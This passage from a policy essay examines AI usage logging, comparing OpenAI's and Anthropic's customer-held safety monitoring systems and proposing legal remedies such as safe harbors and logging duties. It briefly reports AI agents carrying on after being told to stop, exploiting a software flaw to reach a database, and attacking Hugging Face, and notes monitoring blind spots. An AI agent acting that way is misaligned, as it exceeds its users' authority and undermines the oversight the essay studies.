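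In Germany, a company that ran its own model would probably need its works council's agreement. Employment Law Worldview notes that an employer could access the usage data if it required staff to use a system it had developed in-house, so the Hamburg reasoning might not apply. The same is probably true of an open-weight model run on the company's own computers. A German employer could therefore face months of negotiation to set up the system that would give it the best records, but much less if staff used private accounts, which would give it almost no records.

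## Whether logs can be kept without the penalty for keeping them

Engineers can reduce the legal penalty for keeping AI logs by changing who holds them and who can read them, and lawmakers can do so by changing the legal consequences for organizations that have them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried the engineering approach since customers objected to Anthropic's 30-day storage rule.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

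Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of misuse spread over several conversations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. The two conversations suggest an attack only when considered together.

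For customers with zero data retention, Private Safety Processing adds a search for patterns across related exchanges to the existing screening of single requests. The customer first sets up storage under its own control for the prompts and answers, and OpenAI's software then examines them. OpenAI wants the software to catch people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate several accounts or disguise a threat as routine research, as well as agents that carry on after the user has told them to stop.

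When the software finds something, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff cannot open the conversation. The customer investigates using information in its own systems, and can choose to share some of it with OpenAI to appeal a decision or help with an inquiry.

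According to its developer documentation, OpenAI can notify a particular customer in writing that a model is no longer eligible for zero retention, and then store the customer's content in one of two ways. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on its own systems, and no person reviews it unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may also read content that its software has flagged.

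According to the documentation, zero retention can also be limited for agents. OpenAI's dedicated interface for agents is not eligible for it, and OpenAI stores the data those agents need until someone deletes it. When an agent sends text to an outside tool, that tool's own retention policy applies. In the scheduling example, the summarizer could therefore still have Dr. Rossi's message even if the AI provider kept nothing.

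OpenAI began introducing the system on September 22, 2026, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for that month, and its documentation now refers customers to one.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system, which entered public beta in November 2026, works in much the same way. It sends prompts and answers to the customer's own account with a cloud company, such as Amazon or Google. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the data arrives. The customer can encrypt the data with its own keys, decide who has access and log every access.

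Anthropic's automated monitor then reads a "rolling window" of this traffic. Anthropic says the monitor looks for, among other things, attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs that someone has stolen a customer's login credentials. It can also detect agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. When the monitor finds a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can collect from its cloud storage or feed into the software it already uses to track security alerts. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to go back to the stored conversations to find out what happened.

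Using Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own service adds a further separation, because the cloud company runs the monitor and the data never leaves its environment.

| | Private Safety Processing, with zero retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | Storage the customer controls | The customer's own cloud account |
| Who controls the encryption keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses to manage them |
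| What the monitor reads | Prompts and answers across related exchanges | Prompts and answers in a rolling window |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | A Safety Case without prompts or answers |
| What the AI company's staff receive | Category and severity | No conversation content |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer |

Anthropic's system has separate options for customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review, so a customer can store the logs itself and still leave some review to Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company to store and move the data.

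It is less clear how long customers have to keep their logs. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, written before the beta, predicted that the 30-day requirement would also apply to customers' storage. The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies.

### What the AI companies give up

Under Anthropic's default policy, approved reviewers can read a flagged conversation. Anthropic accepts that this is useful, because a person can confirm real misuse and dismiss false alarms. Under the new systems, the customer's staff do this review instead. They may know the business better but will probably have seen fewer attacks.

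The customer is well placed to investigate when it is the victim. Anthropic says some recent misuse involved stolen customer credentials, and a bank would want to know that a stranger was using its account. But if the bank's own managers were misusing the model, the alert would go to the organization responsible for the misuse. OpenAI could still act on the alert's category and severity, but it couldn't see the evidence unless it invoked Safety Retention.

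The AI company also loses material it could use to fix its model. METR could explain why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI held the agents' reasoning and let outsiders examine it. If similar agents had been working for 50 customers, each with its own storage, METR might have needed 50 permissions. Separate storage could also make it harder to spot attacks divided among several customers, unless the monitors can compare what they find in different companies' data. Neither company explains in its announcement whether they can.

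Customers have to trust the monitor, because the monitoring software has to decrypt their conversations to read them, wherever they are. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a promise that employees cannot see the data from a promise that the company's systems cannot.

Confidential computing can make that promise easier to check. A protected part of a computer processes data that even the machine's operator can't inspect, and remote attestation lets an outsider verify which software is running there. Sai Deep Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work in this area, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such tools can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. An update could change how a monitor behaves after an auditor has approved it.

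Neither company had published an independent audit of its design when *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* appeared, and neither seems to have done so since. A recent experiment suggests that customers should want one. The security company Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million bait prompts, some containing Amazon Web Services keys, to see whether anyone would steal them. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the experiment found three providers that attackers had breached, and that someone tested stolen keys within hours. McDaniel concludes that zero data retention is "a promise, not a control." McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sells software for finding exposed keys and so benefits from that conclusion, but customers have no easy way to check that a provider has deleted a prompt.

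### Does the customer now have a reason not to look?

Under ordinary zero retention, a deployer could avoid having any log by not building one. A customer that relies on either of the new systems cannot do this, because each needs stored conversations to work. In effect, the AI company has created a private record-keeping duty and enforces it by controlling access to its models. The firm in the earlier worked example would lose $25,000 a year by logging, which it would accept if the newest model were worth more than that to it. Otherwise, it could use an older Claude model with zero retention or run an open-weight model.

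A customer that uses one of these systems holds both the log and the alert, which makes it harder to plead ignorance. Someone suing the customer could ask why it ignored a severe alert, and OpenAI's record of the alert's category and severity might help prove that the customer received it.

But the customer still has to decide whether to investigate. An alert that omits the prompts shows only that something may be wrong, so the security team has to open the conversations to learn the details. Those details could reveal a data breach that the company has to report, or become evidence in an injured person's lawsuit. A lawyer might therefore advise the team to leave the investigation to outside counsel and put little in writing, as lawyers already advise after cyberattacks.

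Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, reached a similar view of OpenAI's design in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site CBINEWS. Gogia says the vendor has the alert but the customer must handle the case, so zero retention shifts the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. Gogia adds that the system detects misuse but doesn't replace a company's own forensic records.

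These designs also move the incentive to stay ignorant from the AI company to its customers. The customers that helped design Anthropic's system may be unusually able to resist that incentive, since they include the largest US banks, which have security teams and regulators who expect them to investigate. Help Net Security notes that this was a self-selected group of large buyers. A small company might leave its alerts unread simply because nobody has the job of reading them.

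Both monitors also look mainly for serious misuse, so they would probably not raise an alert if an email agent sent a patient's diagnosis to the wrong person. The employer would have a record of the mistake, but only someone who already suspected it would have a reason to search for it.

### A protected category of security records

Lawmakers could start by defining which AI logs an organization may keep for security, and for how long. A rule might allow a company to keep tool calls, permissions and error codes for a year, and encrypted prompts and answers for 90 days. A company that followed it would not have to pay a lawyer to justify each period. Such a rule would address the uncertainty behind the Telemetry Paradox and mostly reduce the privacy compliance cost in the worked example. The CNIL already does something similar for metadata by advising organizations to keep access logs for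 six months to a year.

A fixed retention period is simple to follow but can easily be the wrong length. When a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder held only two hours of sound. Nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the emergency. Congress voted later that year to require 25-hour recorders. An AI logging rule would also need a way to change the period if it proves wrong, and a provision letting a company keep particular logs longer once it suspects an incident.

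Privacy advocates could also object that companies would call almost anything a security record. The rule would have to list the permitted data, since a general reference to "security purposes" might cover every message an employee wrote. But it is difficult to list which content to keep, because nobody can predict which sentence will explain an agent's mistake.

### A bar on other uses

A second rule would stop companies from using security logs for anything but security, such as timing employees' breaks or training a model. Cockpit voice recorders are again a precedent. They record everything pilots say to each other, which is far more intrusive than most office monitoring. US airlines have to install them, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not use the recordings to fine pilots or suspend their licenses. Accident investigators may publish relevant parts of the transcript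 but not the audio.

Such a bar could also persuade some employees to switch back from private chatbots to the company's, if they trusted it. It would help less in Germany, where works councils keep their right of co-determination even when an employer makes such a promise.

The main objection to a strict bar is that it could keep evidence from people with a good claim to it. An employee dismissed after the dispute over the union meeting might need the agent's log to prove why the employer fired them. US law lets a judge give a party access to a cockpit recording if the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial. A similar exception for AI logs would protect the employee, but it would also leave the company with some of the litigation risk that makes it want to delete the logs.

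A ban on certain uses of the logs is also hard to enforce. A manager who has read an employee's prompts while investigating a fault can't forget them at the next performance review. Keeping the logs with a separate security team and recording who opens them would help. Anthropic has a feature of this kind, called Access Transparency, which turns on automatically for some customers when they add their own encryption key.

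### A safe harbor for incidents that companies find and report

A safe harbor would reduce or remove the penalty for a company that looked for incidents, reported them promptly and fixed the cause. US states have tried this with pollution. Oregon passed the first law protecting environmental self-audits in 1993, and more than 20 other states followed. Some of these laws create a privilege, which keeps the audit documents out of court. Others give immunity from some penalties to companies that disclose and correct what they find.

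The Environmental Protection Agency has offered a federal version since 1995. A company that reports a violation within 21 days of finding it, and corrects it, can avoid the punitive part of the fine, but it still has to pay back any significant profit it made by breaking the law. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) examined which facilities used the EPA's offer. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had immunity for the violations they disclosed, or if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Short and Toffel's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Companies that volunteer may be more conscientious to begin with, so some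 of that improvement might have happened anyway.

Other evidence is less encouraging. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that companies reported with those the EPA found itself, and found that the self-reported ones were typically smaller, often paperwork failures. A 1998 survey for the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that facilities in states with audit laws did more audits. The laws may therefore have done more to encourage companies to report violations they knew about than to look for others, and looking for problems matters most for AI logs.

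Aviation has a longer record with confidential reports. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. NASA was chosen because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the FAA, which could punish them. A pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, as long as it involved no crime or accident. The system has received more than two million reports.

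That number shows that people will report mistakes if they trust the recipient. Researchers can't tell from it how many accidents the system has prevented, because no comparable group of pilots went without the system. People also choose what to report, so the reports don't measure how common a mistake is.

An AI log is more like the data that an airliner's computers record automatically. Under another voluntary program, airlines analyze these data for signs of danger and share combined results with the FAA. The FAA has agreed not to use data from an approved program to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. A similar program for AI agents could let deployers search their logs for near misses without creating evidence that a regulator would use against them.

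The strongest objection to such protection is that it helps wrongdoers keep secrets. The EPA opposed state privilege laws for this reason. The log may be the only evidence available to someone harmed by an AI agent, and a privilege could leave that person unable to prove a claim. Immunity from a regulator's fine is easier to defend, since the victim can still sue. But that safe harbor would do little for a company that fears lawsuits more than fines.

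The EPA's policy covers only violations that a company finds voluntarily, not through monitoring that the law requires. If lawmakers copied that condition into a safe harbor for AI, a provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act would get no credit for an incident it found in its mandatory logs. They could instead reward the provider for reading the logs and reporting promptly.

### Treating companies as knowing what they should have known

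Lawmakers could also remove the advantage of ignorance by treating companies as knowing what they should have discovered, a standard called constructive knowledge. US workplace safety law already uses it. An employer can be liable for a serious hazard it didn't know about if it could have discovered it with reasonable diligence. Applied to AI, the standard would start a reporting deadline when a careful company would have noticed the incident, even if the company involved never opened its logs.

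Alerts from the new monitoring systems would make such a rule easier to apply. A court could reasonably expect a bank to read a severe alert within a day or two. Deciding what a company should have noticed without an alert would be much harder. Anthropic had to scan 481 million transcripts to check for incidents in its own tests. With hindsight, almost any line in a log can also look like a warning.

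A company that feared being judged in hindsight might read all its logs, which would widen surveillance of employees and customers. Similarly, Diab predicts that AI companies would over-report threats if they had to report them. Lawmakers could limit the surveillance by applying the standard only to what a company's own AI agents did, such as opening a file or using a password, and not to what people told them.

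### Minimum logging duties

The most direct remedy is to require logs, as the AI Act will do for high-risk systems. Companies then can't gain by recording nothing, and their competitors face the same burden. But requiring companies to store logs doesn't ensure that anyone reads them, and the requirement also needs enforcement, as New York City's little-used audit law for hiring tools suggests.

A legal duty to keep records can intrude too far on privacy. A 2006 EU directive required telephone and internet companies to keep the metadata, but not the content, of everyone's communications for between six months and two years, so that the police could use it to investigate serious crime. The EU's Court of Justice struck the directive down in 2014, holding that it interfered with privacy more than was strictly necessary, in part because it covered people with no connection to crime.

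A duty to log AI agents' actions would be narrower, and its main purpose would be to explain product failures. But if most office work passed through agents, their logs could reveal as much about people's lives as telephone records do. A duty limited to risky uses, with strict rules on police access, would be more likely to survive a similar challenge.

### The worked example again

These remedies might work together for the invented firm in the earlier example, which expects logging to cost $55,000 a year and bring a benefit of $30,000. A perfect safe harbor would remove the $200,000 in reporting and litigation costs after an incident, but expected costs would still be $35,000, above the benefit. If clearer rules on security records also cut privacy compliance costs from $15,000 to $5,000, the total would fall to $25,000 and the firm would log.

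| Change in the law | Expected cost of logging | Expected benefit of logging | Does the firm log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $55,000 | $30,000 | No |
| Privacy compliance falls to $5,000 | $45,000 | $30,000 | No |
| Safe harbor removes the $200,000 | $35,000 | $30,000 | No |
| Both changes | $25,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| $1 million fine for missing logs, after 20% of incidents | $55,000 | $50,000 | No |
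| The same fine, after 30% of incidents | $55,000 | $60,000 | Yes |

A partial safe harbor would be enough. With privacy compliance at $5,000, the firm would still log if it faced up to $50,000 in legal costs after an incident. Lawmakers could therefore waive three-quarters of the $200,000 in legal costs and leave the rest to compensate victims. If victims lost much more than $50,000, the safe harbor would encourage logging at their expense.

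Constructive knowledge could achieve the same result without taking anything from victims. Suppose the firm had to pay the $200,000 whenever an incident came to light, whether or not it had kept logs. If every incident eventually came to light, logging would add nothing to the firm's legal costs, just as under a perfect safe harbor. With privacy compliance costing $5,000, the firm would log as long as more than 75% of unlogged incidents came to light. That rate may be realistic for an agent that breaks into another company, but not for one that quietly leaks a few medical records.

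A fine for missing logs is enough on its own to make logging worthwhile for this firm if it follows more than 25% of incidents. The firm then expects to pay more than $25,000 a year in fines, which is more than it saves by not keeping logs. But a regulator may never hear of an incident that left no record. Routine inspections avoid this problem because an inspector can check whether a firm keeps logs before anything has gone wrong. If the $1 million fine applied to any firm that failed such a check, a regulator would need to inspect only a little over 2.5% of firms each year to make logging worthwhile for this firm.
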